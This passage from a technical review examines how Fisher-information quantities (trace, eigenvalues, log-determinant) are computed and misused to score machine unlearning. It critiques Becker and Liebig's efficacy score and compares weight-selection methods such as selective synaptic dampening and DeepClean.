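A refinement called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's principal directions but recalculates the curvature, or eigenvalue, along each one. This restores the correct trace for each layer, because the curvatures along any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the trace. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong and Mlodozeniec, 2025) tested such approximations in influence functions, which trace a model's predictions back to its training data. More accurate approximations consistently gave better results, and K-FAC's incorrect eigenvalues caused most of the error.

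These approximations are unnecessary for a small forget set. With 100 images and ten classes, there are 1,000 score vectors. If we multiply each vector by the square root of its class's probability and use the results as the columns of a matrix G, the Fisher matrix is GGᵀ. GᵀG is only 1,000 by 1,000 but has the same nonzero eigenvalues, so it gives the exact trace, largest eigenvalue and log-determinant. G takes up about 2.3 gigabytes.

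### Trace, largest eigenvalue and log-determinant

Adding independent noise of variance s² to every weight changes the predictions by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of about ½s² times the trace. The largest eigenvalue determines how much the predictions change when the weights move a given distance in the most sensitive direction. The log-determinant combines the curvatures in all directions and appears in the code length as ½ log det(I + cF), where c is λ²/β.

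Three matrices for a pair of weights show how the summaries differ. The last column uses c = 1.

| Fisher matrix | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | ½ log det(I + F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal entries 1 and 1, off-diagonal entries 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Diagonal entries 1 and 1, off-diagonal entries 0.99 | 2 | 1.99 | 0.55 |
| Diagonal entries 2 and 0, off-diagonal entries 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.55 |

When the off-diagonal entries are 0.99, the two weights nearly duplicate each other, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes the predictions. The trace adds only the diagonal entries, so it counts both weights in full despite this correlation.

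The trace is the easiest of the three to estimate, and it needs no added constant. The largest eigenvalue ignores all but one direction. The log-determinant accounts for correlations, but it needs an added constant because the Fisher matrix of a large network on a small dataset always has directions with no curvature. For each image, the ten scores sum to zero when weighted by the class probabilities, so at most nine of them are independent. The matrix for 100 images and ten classes therefore has rank at most 900, and the empirical Fisher has rank at most 100. The curvature is exactly zero along at least 566,534 of the 567,434 directions, which makes the determinant zero.

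The identity matrix in the coding cost solves this problem, but the result still depends on c. If the other 900 directions are sharply curved, a tenfold increase in c adds about 1,036 nats. A common alternative adds a small constant ε to the diagonal of F and takes the logarithm of the determinant. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the flat directions alone contribute about −7.8 million. This cancels in a comparison between two versions of the same network with the same ε, but a single value is meaningless unless ε is stated. Thomas and colleagues had a similar problem when inverting the Hessian, and they discarded every eigenvalue below a fixed fraction of the largest. The choice of cutoff also affects the result.

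### What singular learning theory proposes

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with models whose Fisher matrix F has directions of zero curvature. In an ordinary model with k weights, the settings that raise the loss by less than ε form an ellipsoid around the best setting, with volume proportional to ε^(k/2)/√det F. When the determinant is zero, these settings no longer form an ellipsoid, and the formula gives infinity.

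The theory instead uses the learning coefficient, the exponent with which the volume shrinks as ε approaches zero. It equals k/2 in an ordinary model and can be much smaller in a singular one.

For example, suppose a model predicts w₂w₁x, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. At x = 1, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to w₁ and w₂ are w₂ and w₁. The Fisher matrix therefore has w₂² and w₁² on the diagonal and w₁w₂ off the diagonal, and its determinant is zero for all weights. If the correct output is 1, every pair of weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly. These pairs form a curve, and the acceptable settings form a thin band around it. The band's area shrinks as ε^(1/2), so the learning coefficient is ½, whereas an ordinary model with two weights has a coefficient of 1.

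If the correct output is 0 and both weights are 0, the whole Fisher matrix is zero, and so is its trace. Changing both weights together still changes the output, and the learning coefficient is still ½, although the area now includes a logarithmic factor. But neither the coefficient nor the coding cost shows which examples the model learned from.

### The same function with different weights

In the same example, the Fisher trace at x = 1 is w₁² + w₂². The trace is 2 for weights (1, 1) and 100.01 for weights (10, 0.1), although the two models make the same predictions for every x. The largest eigenvalue also rises from 2 to 100.01, and ½ log det(I + F) rises from 0.55 to 2.31, but the learning coefficient stays at ½.

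Ordinary engineering choices have the same effect. If one developer stores pixel values from 0 to 1 and another stores them from 0 to 255, the second can get the same function by dividing the first layer's weights by 255, which makes the Fisher entries for those weights 65,025 times larger. Developers also often add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, when fine-tuning. In the two-weight model that sum equals the trace, so weight decay can move the weights from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1) and lower the trace by a factor of 50 without changing the predictions.

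The product JᵀFJ does not have this problem. Suppose new parameters ζ determine the old ones through a smooth, invertible function θ(ζ), and let K be the table of derivatives of θ with respect to ζ. By the chain rule, each score in the new parameters is Kᵀ times the old score. Averaging the outer products gives the rule that Soen and Sun state for a change of parameters:

F_ζ = KᵀF_θK

J measures how the trained parameters respond to the data. The chain rule gives J_θ = KJ_ζ, and therefore

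J_ζᵀF_ζJ_ζ = J_ζᵀKᵀF_θKJ_ζ = J_θᵀF_θJ_θ

Suppose raising one training value by a small amount d moves both weights from 1 to 1 + 0.1d. The prediction then changes by 0.2d, and JᵀFJ is 0.2² = 0.04. In the rewritten model, the weights move from 10 to 10 + d and from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.01d. The prediction changes by 0.1 × d + 10 × 0.01d = 0.2d, so JᵀFJ is again 0.04. Without F, JᵀJ rises from 0.02 to 1.0001.

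This result compares two parameterizations of the same trained models. Training separately in each one may produce different functions, because a gradient descent step of a given length has a different effect in each. The analyst should therefore convert the trained weights to the new parameters instead of retraining.

### What to report

The matrix's name alone doesn't identify it. For example, *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the "diagonal Fisher" that uses the dataset's labels, which makes it the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. The paper then mentions the empirical Fisher as an alternative.

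To make a result reproducible, a report needs to give:

- the exact inputs and how the developer scaled them, with the random seed if they are a sample
- the label rule, the number of draws per input and, for a language model, the source of the preceding text
- whether the software squared the gradients before or after combining examples, and the batch size
- the parts of the matrix kept, and which weights and biases they cover
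- whether the result is a sum or an average, and over what (examples, tokens or weights)
- the summary number, with any added constant or eigenvalue cutoff
- the network's architecture and the saved weights, since rescaling them can change the result
- the settings for dropout and batch normalisation, which can make one example's gradient depend on chance or on the rest of the batch
- the spread of the result over repeated random draws

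The saved weights must also come from the same point in training as the measurement the trace is compared with. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* found that its trace estimate for a prompt correlated with how much the model's reward varied on that prompt, but only when both measurements came from the same checkpoint.

For the digit classifier, this description would be sufficient: "We calculated the Fisher trace for all 567,434 weights and biases in the attached file, summed over all 100 training images of the digit 3, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. We weighted all ten classes by the model's probabilities and squared each score separately. We used natural logarithms and no dropout, batch normalisation or random sampling."

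## Scoring a model after unlearning with the Fisher trace

Becker and Liebig treat a high empirical Fisher trace on the forget set as a sign of successful forgetting. Their experiments led them to reject both of their hypotheses about this score. In those experiments, the trace mostly reflected how badly the model fits the forget set, and that fit can change a great deal while the information in the weights stays the same.

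### Why they wanted a new score

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) introduced one of the unlearning methods that Becker and Liebig test. Graves et al. evaluated it using accuracy and attacks, but warned that neither measures how much information a model has retained. They knew of no method that claimed to measure everything a model could leak.

Becker and Liebig divide unlearning methods into three groups. Some provably delete the data exactly and need no test. Others satisfy certified removal, which means that for any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in that set is within a factor of e^ε of the probability that retraining without the deleted data does, where ε is a small tolerance. Both groups tend to rely on strong assumptions or lose accuracy. The remaining methods have no guarantee, so developers have to test the result.

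Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Testing with an attack usually requires training an attack model, and if unlearning and testing together take more computation than retraining, the developer may as well retrain. A failed attack is also weak evidence of forgetting, because the attacker may have chosen poor settings, or someone may invent a better attack later. Becker and Liebig therefore want a score that needs only the unlearned model and the forget set.

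They also want to score forgetting separately from accuracy on the retain set and from running time. If one score combined forgetting with accuracy, a developer could raise the score by making the model more accurate without making it forget anything.

### The score and its upper bound

The efficacy score is one divided by the empirical Fisher trace, which is the average squared length of the gradients on the examples to be forgotten. If the trace is zero, the score is infinite. Despite the name, a lower score counts as better forgetting, and the best possible score is zero.

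Becker and Liebig also derive a bound that needs only the average gradient. For one weight, let g₁ to gₙ be the gradients of the n examples and ḡ their average. Then

(1/n) Σ gᵢ² − ḡ² = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)²

The right-hand side is a variance, so it is never negative. Adding up over all the weights shows that the trace is at least the squared length of the average gradient, which is the gradient of the average loss L. (Becker and Liebig reach the same result with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) Taking reciprocals reverses the inequality:

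efficacy score ≤ 1/‖∇L‖²

The trace exceeds its bound by the total variance of the gradients. Kunstner and colleagues show the matrix version of this identity. The bound is exact for a single example, but it is useless when the gradients cancel. For the coin that landed heads in seven of ten tosses, the trace at the trained parameter is 4.76 per toss and the score is 0.21, but the upper bound on the score is infinite because the average gradient is zero.

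In the experiments, the bound was about ten times the score, and its distributions had the same shapes and order as the score's. Becker and Liebig conclude that the bound is suitable for comparing unlearning results. But a factor of ten means that the average gradient accounts for only a tenth of the trace, so the order could change if an unlearning method made the gradients of different images more or less alike. Also, although a low bound guarantees a low score, the score can also be low when the bound is high.

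The bound saves less computation than it appears to. Becker and Liebig count one gradient computation for the bound and one per example for the score, but a backward pass over the whole forget set still processes every example. The bound mainly avoids the work of keeping each example's gradient separate, and in a fully connected network like theirs, software can calculate the exact trace without that work.

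### The experiment

Becker and Liebig used the first 100 images of each class from MNIST's handwritten digits and from the CIFAR-10 photographs, which they converted to greyscale. On each dataset, they trained 20 copies of a five-layer network from different random starting points. The forget set contained 1%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the images in a single class, which was the digit 3 in MNIST and class 8 in CIFAR-10.

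The experiment compared three methods. Retraining used the same initial weights and settings as the original training. Fisher forgetting adds random noise to each trained weight, in an amount that depends on the Fisher matrix of the retain set. In amnesiac unlearning, the developer saves the change in the weights after every training batch and later subtracts the changes from batches that contained an image from the forget set.

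Becker and Liebig also ran a membership inference attack from an IBM software library. The attack uses only the model's outputs, and they averaged its estimated probability of membership over the forget set. They trained each attack on the attacked model's own training data, so it resembles an auditor's test more than an outsider's attack. With 40 networks and six fractions, they attacked the original models 240 times and applied each unlearning method 240 times.

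The researchers expected that unlearning would always lower the efficacy score on the forget set, and that a lower score would always mean a less successful attack. The table gives average accuracies for the digit networks.

| Method | Share of the 3s removed | Retain set | Forget set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Retraining | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
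| Retraining | 50% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Retraining | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Fisher forgetting | any | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 1% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 10% | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 100% | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Training raised the efficacy score on the target class. Retraining without some of the images lowered it, and the drop was larger when more images were removed. Fisher forgetting lowered it only slightly at every noise setting, and the networks still classified every forget image correctly. Becker and Liebig attribute this to the implementation, which clips the values in the Fisher approximation. Perfect accuracy on a small forget set doesn't indicate that forgetting failed, because networks retrained without 10% of the 3s also classified the missing images perfectly. But networks retrained without any 3s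 classified none of them correctly.

Amnesiac unlearning also lowered the score compared with the original model, except when the forget set was a single image. But the score rose as the forget set grew, whereas it fell with retraining. Every method made the attack less successful, and more so as the forget set grew. Under amnesiac unlearning, lower scores therefore went with more successful attacks. Becker and Liebig rejected both hypotheses.

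For single images, the original networks' scores ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10¹³. A score of 10¹³ means a trace of 10⁻¹³, which is possible only if the network gives the recorded label a probability within about 0.0000003 of one. In single precision, PyTorch's default, that gap is about five rounding steps. If the probability rounds to exactly one, the score becomes infinite.

The scores varied less for larger forget sets, probably because the worst-fitted images dominate the average. This means one badly fitted image can hide many memorised ones. If 99 images each have a trace of 0.000001 and one has a trace of 1, the average is about 0.01 and the score is about 100. The score would hardly change if the model had memorised the 99 images more firmly and their traces were a thousand times smaller.

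Becker and Liebig moved the CIFAR-10 results to an appendix because they showed the same patterns. However, the CIFAR-10 networks are a weaker test because they fit their training data poorly. On average, the original networks correctly classified only about 55% of the retain set. The networks retrained without the whole class correctly classified only 24% of their training images, which makes them a poor reference for unlearning.

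### What amnesiac unlearning removes

Graves and colleagues recommend amnesiac unlearning for small deletions. In their tests, accuracy stayed close to its original level when they reversed 1% or less of the batches. When they removed one of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100, which meant reversing about 6% of the batches, accuracy fell but recovered after a little more training.

Becker and Liebig went far beyond that range. With 1,000 images in batches of 32, a single forget image affects one of the 32 updates in each pass through the data, or about 3%. If the batches are random, removing ten images reverses about 27% of the updates, and removing all the 3s reverses more than 95%. Becker and Liebig only subtracted the updates, without the extra training that Graves and colleagues recommend after large deletions. The resulting accuracy on the retain set was 0.13, close to what guessing among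 ten classes would give. A failed attack on such a network is little evidence of targeted forgetting, because the network's outputs reveal little about any image.

Amnesiac unlearning is not exact, even for small deletions. Graves and colleagues point out that each update depends on the weights at that moment, so subtracting one update does not produce the model that training without it would have produced. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and training moves it halfway towards 10, to 5, and then halfway towards 2, to 3.5. To delete the 10, amnesiac unlearning subtracts the first update of 5 and leaves −1.5, whereas training on the 2 alone would have given 1.

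The remaining step of −1.5 was half the distance from 5 to 2, so it still depends on the deleted number. Anyone who knows the 2, the starting point and the training rule can work back from −1.5 to 5, and from 5 to the deleted number, 10. Raising the deleted number by 1 would raise the parameter by 0.25 before unlearning and lower it by 0.25 afterwards. At any fixed level of noise, the Fisher information about the deleted number is therefore the same before and after unlearning.

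The efficacy score does not measure this at all. If the loss is half the squared distance to the number, the empirical Fisher value at 10 is the squared distance.

| Parameter | Empirical Fisher at 10 | Efficacy score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 3.5 | 42.25 | 0.024 |
| Retrained on the 2 alone, 1 | 81 | 0.012 |
| After amnesiac unlearning, −1.5 | 132.25 | 0.0076 |

The score ranks amnesiac unlearning above exact retraining, although one leaves the deleted number fully recoverable and the other removes its influence entirely.

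### Why training lowers the trace

Training lowers the trace because gradients at recorded labels shrink as the model fits those labels better. This happened with two classes in the one-weight logistic model, and it also happens with ten classes.

Raising one of a network's output biases raises its logit by the same amount, so for one image the biases add ten squared errors to the trace, one for each class. The error is the predicted probability minus one for the recorded class, and the predicted probability for every other class. Averaging the sum of these squared errors over labels drawn from the model gives the corresponding Fisher value. The table compares three predictions for an image of a 3, with the leftover probability spread evenly over the other classes.

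| Prediction | Empirical Fisher | Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every class, as before training | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 for the 3, as after training | 0.0000011 | 0.0020 |
| 0.999 for a wrong class, as after retraining without 3s | 2.0 | 0.0020 |

The trace is lowest when the network has memorised the image and highest when it is confidently wrong about it. This explains why retraining lowered the score more as the forget set grew. If only 10% of the 3s are missing, the retrained network learns from the other 90% and still recognises the missing ones. When all the 3s are missing, it misclassifies every one. Neither network trained on the missing images, so neither has residual information about them, but their scores differ.

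Fit can also explain the opposite trend under amnesiac unlearning. Reversing some of the updates leaves a partly trained network that may be confidently wrong about many images. Reversing nearly all of them returns the network towards its initial state, where its predictions are less confident and its errors are smaller. The trace then falls and the score rises towards its value before training, as Becker and Liebig observed.

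Replacing the empirical Fisher with the Fisher matrix would not solve the problem, because the Fisher matrix has the same value in the table for a memorised image as for a confidently misclassified one. Both matrices approach zero when a classifier fits every label almost perfectly. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) argues that this happens at any optimum and that the two matrices therefore behave very similarly, but for the coin both equal 47.6 at the trained parameter. The two matrices also differ greatly once a network is confidently wrong about an image.

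The trace depends on more than fit, because each gradient also reflects how strongly the logits respond to the weights. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the empirical Fisher of a language model with 6 billion parameters decreased even though the model fit the forget set worse. They made 100 successive deletion requests, each time training the model to raise its loss on the forget set. At a high learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero, and brief retraining on the forgotten texts raised it only to 2.1%. The Fisher's diagonal entries, measured on texts from the forget set, shifted to lower values and stayed there.

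The Fisher matrix entries changed in a similar way on texts from the retain set, so the shift reflects general damage to the model. Such a shift would normally lower the trace and raise the efficacy score, possibly because the damage makes the logits so unresponsive to the weights that this outweighs the larger errors. The model would then seem to have forgotten less, although it had lost almost all its ability.

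### Information or uncertainty

Becker and Liebig interpret the same trace in three ways: as the amount of information the parameters carry about the dataset, as how much the parameters can vary while still describing the dataset equally well, and as the epistemic uncertainty of the parameters. They expect unlearning to reduce the information and increase the uncertainty, but a single number cannot decrease and increase at the same time.

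For the uncertainty interpretation, they cite Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, as opposed to randomness in the outcomes. Someone who knows a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, but has no epistemic uncertainty about its bias.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that a sharply peaked likelihood leaves relatively little uncertainty about the parameters, while a flat one leaves a lot, because many nearby parameter values fit almost equally well. In large samples, the covariance of the estimated parameters is approximately the inverse of the Fisher matrix, so more Fisher information means less uncertainty. To summarise the uncertainty in one number, they suggest "the trace (of the inverse) or the smallest eigenvalue". Becker and Liebig use the trace of the Fisher matrix itself, so a larger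 value means less uncertainty, whereas a larger trace of the inverse means more.

The reversal is easy to see with a single parameter, such as a coin's probability of heads. Ten tosses with seven heads give a Fisher value of 47.6 and a variance of 1/47.6, or 0.021. A thousand tosses with the same proportion of heads give 4,762 and 0.00021, so a larger Fisher value means less uncertainty about the coin. The efficacy score is the reciprocal of the trace, so a high score would mean high uncertainty, but Becker and Liebig take it to mean low uncertainty. They also describe the trace as the room the parameters have to vary, which is backwards for the same reason.

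Neither interpretation of the trace therefore supports the score. If the trace measures information, the experimental results imply that training on the images removed information about them. If it measures uncertainty, the results are in the expected direction, but the mathematics in the cited source contradicts this interpretation.

Inverting the matrix would not fix the score either. For the digit network and 100 images, almost all eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher are zero both before and after unlearning, so it has no inverse. Adding a small constant to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible, but the directions with zero eigenvalues then contribute almost all of the inverse's trace, and their contribution depends only on the constant.

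Hüllermeier and Waegeman also describe a measure of epistemic uncertainty about a single prediction. To calculate it, one trains several networks and subtracts the average entropy of their individual predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. If one network is 99.9% sure that an image shows a 5 and another is 99.9% sure that it shows an 8, the result is about 0.99 bits. Becker and Liebig had 20 networks per dataset, so they could have calculated this measure. But it would measure ignorance about the label rather than retained information about the image. For example, networks retrained without 10% of the 3s still agree on what the missing images show.

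### The defence of the score

According to Becker and Liebig, the hypotheses were rejected because the unlearning methods don't all move the parameters in the same direction. Retraining produces the reference model, and Fisher forgetting is meant to hide the difference between the current model and that reference. Amnesiac unlearning moves the model back towards its state before training. They conclude that different kinds of unlearning may need different measures, and that their score is useful for methods that move the parameters towards the retrained model.

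This restriction removes most of the score's value, because an auditor would need to know that a method moves the model towards the retrained one before using the score to check whether the method has worked. Two methods support the defence, but retraining needs no test, and after Fisher forgetting the model still classified every forget image correctly. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, describe Becker and Liebig's results as "inconsistent with theoretical intuition".

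Suppose a developer replaces a network's final classifier with random weights and leaves the earlier layers alone. Accuracy collapses and attacks fail, but the earlier layers still contain whatever they learned from the forget set. Becker and Liebig use this example to show the weakness of accuracy and attacks, but their own efficacy score has the same problem, because it would improve too. The new classifier's predictions are vague, which raises the contribution of the output biases in the earlier table from about 0.000001 to 0.90.

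Jeon and colleagues tested a more refined version on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They froze every layer except the last, which they trained to copy the original model's outputs with one class blocked. This took 6.2 seconds, and under a membership inference attack the resulting model was closer to the retrained model than were those produced by five established unlearning methods. A model that gives the blocked class almost no probability has large gradients on that class's images, so it would also get a low efficacy score. *An Illusion of Unlearning* (2026) checks for such cases by measuring accuracy both at the output and with a new simple classifier trained on the network's internal features.

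### How the score meets the four requirements

The efficacy score does not meet the requirement to agree with retraining, because a method can score better than retraining by making the model more wrong about the forget set. An auditor could compare the score with those of several retrained models, but would then lose the score's main advantage, which is that it doesn't require retraining. Even a perfect match would not be enough, since in the five-number example a reversible subtraction gave the same parameter as retraining.

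The score also fails the requirement to improve only when information is lost. In the same example, another reversible subtraction lowered the score from 1/36 to 1/256.

The score also changes when the same function is written with different weights. In the model that multiplies two weights, changing them from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) lowers the score by a factor of 50 for any recorded output the model does not fit exactly.

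The only requirement the score meets is that it takes little compute. Retraining the digit network without the 3s means processing 900 images in each of 50 epochs, or 45,000 forward and backward passes, while calculating the trace takes 100. But the average loss on the same 100 images takes even less compute, because it needs only the forward passes. It also measures fit directly, and it stays the same if someone changes the weights in a way that leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

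## Comparing Fisher values between datasets and between models

A single Fisher value does not show whether a model retains information about the forget set. An auditor might measure an empirical Fisher trace of 0.3 there, but even a model retrained without the forget set has a positive trace on it. Researchers therefore compare values. Some compare the forget set with the retain set in one model to find the weights that matter mainly to the forget set. Others measure one dataset in the original model, in the unlearned model, and again after relearning, which means briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model to see how quickly the removed ability returns.

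### Finding the weights that matter mainly to the forget set

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, edit a trained image classifier without training it any further. For each weight they compute two diagonal Fisher entries, one over the forget set (F_f) and one over the whole training set (F_D). They change a weight only if

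F_f > αF_D

and then multiply it by λF_D/F_f, or by 1 if that is smaller. In most of their tests α was 10 and λ was 1. A weight whose entry is 30 times larger on the forget set then shrinks to a thirtieth of its value, while a weight with a ratio of 8 stays as it was. They also describe a cruder rule that sets every weight with a nonzero entry on the forget set to zero. Most weights probably have such an entry, so this rule would destroy the model's accuracy on the retain set as well.

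Using the whole training set instead of the retain set lets a developer compute F_D once, store it, and delete the data. Foster and colleagues argue that the substitution hardly matters, because forget sets are usually small. We can check this. Both entries must be averages over examples, since with sums F_D could never be smaller than F_f. If the forget set makes up a fraction f of the data, and F_r is the entry on the retain set, then F_D = fF_f + (1 − f)F_r. The condition becomes

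F_f/F_r > α(1 − f)/(1 − αf)

The same α is much stricter for larger forget sets. With α = 10, a weight needs a ratio of 11 to qualify when f is 1%, and 19 when f is 5%, as in the experiment that removed one of 20 classes. When f is 10%, no weight can qualify.

In *DeepClean*, Shi, Ghalyan and colleagues (2023) divide each weight's empirical Fisher entry on the forget set by its entry on the retain set. They zero every weight whose ratio exceeds a threshold γ, freeze the others, and retrain the zeroed weights on the retain set for one to three epochs. They used γ = 2 to remove a whole class, and usually 1.1 to remove a random tenth of the data. They interpret a large entry to mean that the dataset contains a lot of information about the weight, which is different from how much the weight retains about the dataset.

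At γ = 1, the rule selected about half of the weights in both settings. Chance alone would produce roughly this result for a random tenth of the data. The model was trained on both sets in the same way, so for each weight the two averages estimate the same quantity, and either can be larger. The rule would probably select even more weights for images the model had never seen, because the model fits them worse and their gradients are larger. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence that training on the forget set shaped a weight.

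### Leakage as an estimation problem

*Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* derives a similar ratio from a model of an attacker. In federated learning, several clients train a shared model without pooling their data, and a client may later ask to have its data's influence removed. The attacker sees the trained weights and tries to estimate t, which is 1 if training included the target data and 0 if it did not. The Cramér–Rao bound requires t to vary smoothly, so the paper lets t take any value from 0 to 1 and multiplies the target data's part of the loss by it.

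It then treats each trained weight as a draw from a normal distribution whose variance is inversely proportional to h, the curvature of the loss for that weight. Changing t changes h, and so changes the variance. If the centre of the distribution stays fixed, the Fisher information about t is half the square of the variance's relative rate of change, or

½(h′/h)²

where h′ is the target data's contribution to h. (The published formula also contains a factor for the amount of noise, but this factor cancels.) The method therefore scores each weight by the squared ratio of its curvature on the target data to its curvature on all the data.

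Given the same curvature values, selective synaptic dampening, DeepClean and the federated method would all rank the weights in a layer in the same order. This is because squaring positive ratios does not change their order, and neither does dividing by the value for the whole dataset instead of the retain set. The methods differ in how many weights they change and how they change them.

The derivation keeps the centre fixed, although removing data usually moves the trained weights. In the example of the five numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, giving the 10 a weight of t makes the mean (10 + 10t)/(4 + t), which changes at a rate of 1.2 when t is 1. With noise of 0.1, this movement provides information of 1.2²/0.1² = 144 about t. The change in variance provides only ½ × (1/5)² = 0.02, and the score includes only this part. If the fifth number were 2.5 instead of 10, the mean would not move but the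 score would be the same, so the score cannot show whether data moved the weights.

### What the edits achieved

Foster and colleagues compared dampening with retraining. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 after removing the rocket class from CIFAR-100 and after removing 100 random images from CIFAR-10. The attack score comes from a membership inference attack on the forget set.

| Measurement | Original | Retrained | Dampened |
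|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket class: retain accuracy | 76.3% | 72.8% | 74.5% |
| Rocket class: forget accuracy | 80.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Rocket class: attack score | 93.4% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Random images: forget accuracy | 95.3% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Random images: attack score | 75.8% | 74.2% | 72.7% |

For the rocket class, dampening changed only 1.7% of the weights and came close to retraining in a fifteenth of the time. The random images are a much weaker test because the original model's attack score was as close to the retrained model's as the dampened model's was. An auditor could not tell from that score whether dampening had removed anything. In a second architecture, a vision transformer, the original model's score (90.8%) was closer to the retrained model's (91.8%) than the dampened model's (85.5%) was.

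DeepClean was also better at removing classes than random images. It lowered accuracy on the removed class to zero in every test, as retraining does. But after DeepClean removed a random tenth of CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 still classified 88% of the forget set correctly, compared with 61% for the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the same network on the retain set brought it closer to the retrained model than DeepClean did, in both accuracy on the forget set and attack score.

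If the ratio locates the forget set's influence, zeroing the selected weights should leave the rest of the model's knowledge intact. Shi and colleagues tried this in a VGG-16 network, without the retraining step. On CIFAR-10, retain accuracy fell to 17% when the forget set was random and to 13% when it was a class, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The model evidently used those weights for the retain set too. When the forget set was one of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100, however, retain accuracy was 99.9%.

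In the federated experiments, the developers reset the highest-scoring 40% of weights in each layer to their initial random values. This reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 10% on both the forget set and the test set. Retraining those weights for one epoch raised test accuracy to 73.0%, compared with 77.7% for full retraining, and membership attacks did little better than chance. These results are good, but they are not evidence that the score found the right weights, because the reset had ruined performance on both sets. The procedure also took about three times as long as full retraining. It would take the same time only if full retraining required 113 epochs, and these models needed 40.

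A better test of the selection rule is to compare it with a random choice of weights. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, did this with ResNet-18. They trained the network to give wrong labels to one class while preserving its accuracy on the others, and varied only which weights could change: the half with the largest average forget gradients, the half with the largest empirical Fisher entries on the forget set, a random half, or all of them.

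On CIFAR-10, every version lowered accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. Habbati and colleagues then tested an attack that used five images of the class to recognise others by their similarity in the network's internal features. It recovered between 93.2% and 93.9% of the images, whichever weights had changed, compared with 41.5% from a retrained model and 25.5% from an untrained one. The choice of weights therefore made no practical difference to what information about the class remained. On CIFAR-100 this attack was inconclusive because it did about equally well on the retrained model, but a simple classifier trained on the features again showed no difference between the choices.

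Their gradient measurements suggest why. On CIFAR-10, before they selected any weights, the later part of the network already held about 92% of the squared forget gradient and about 95% of the squared retain gradient. The selections for different classes also overlapped heavily, at least as much as they overlapped with a selection computed from the retain set. They ranked weights by forget-set entries alone, so the experiment does not directly test a ratio rule. Dividing by the retain set's entries would cancel a concentration that both sets share, so a ratio might select weights more specific to the forget set, but testing this would require running the same control.

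Locating weights may still limit the damage that unlearning does to other abilities. *CLUE* (2025) compares methods for language models and reports that those that locate weights first preserve retained and general abilities significantly better than those that fine-tune without doing so. But preserving other abilities is separate from removing information, and according to *LACUNA* (2026), earlier studies found that the success of unlearning and model editing did not causally depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods picked.

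### Why the value that guided an edit should not grade it

If a method chooses weights by their Fisher values, a later improvement in those values is poor evidence that the method worked. *LACUNA* describes a similar circularity in tests of localisation. If researchers use one attribution method to decide where a model stores a fact, another method's score only measures how well the two agree. Its testbed avoids this by fixing where the model will store each piece of knowledge before training on it.

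Dampening can change Fisher values without any loss of information. It multiplies each selected weight by a factor that is normally above zero, so anyone who kept the two lists of Fisher entries could divide by the same factors and restore the original model. In the model that multiplies two weights, both weights start at 1. If a developer dampens the first weight to 0.1, the second weight's Fisher entry at x = 1 falls from 1 to 0.01, and the trace falls from 2 to 1.01. The developer can reverse this by dividing the first weight by 0.1. An outsider without the factors may find recovery much harder, but the trace does not measure that difficulty.

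With an empirical Fisher, successful class removal seems more likely to raise the selected weights' ratios than to lower them, because the model then fits the retain set well and misclassifies the forget set. For the output biases, the ratio could reach almost two million. Shi and colleagues, however, state that resetting and retraining the selected weights reduces their ratios. An auditor who wanted a low ratio would reject a model that closely resembles a retrained one. Auditors should instead grade the model using a comparison that was not used to choose the weights, such as one with several retrained models.

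### One dataset in the original, unlearned and relearned models

Xu and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and compared the same language model before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. In their main tests, the forget set was scientific abstracts and code for Yi-6B, and mathematical reasoning problems for Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared six versions of three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set, negative preference optimisation penalises agreement with the forget set, and random labelling replaces the correct outputs with random ones. Some versions add a term that protects the retain set. They made either one deletion request or a series of up to 100, and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

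The paper's appendix defines the Fisher entries as the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, averaged over examples. The paper plots a histogram of these entries for each layer and calls it a spectrum, although the histogram does not show the matrix's eigenvalues.

The histograms moved slightly after one unlearning request and returned to their original positions after relearning. Gradient ascent lowered forget accuracy from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate. Relearning often recovered most of the lost accuracy, bringing it back to about 77% for some methods. Repeated requests did far more damage. The table gives the results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, whose original accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

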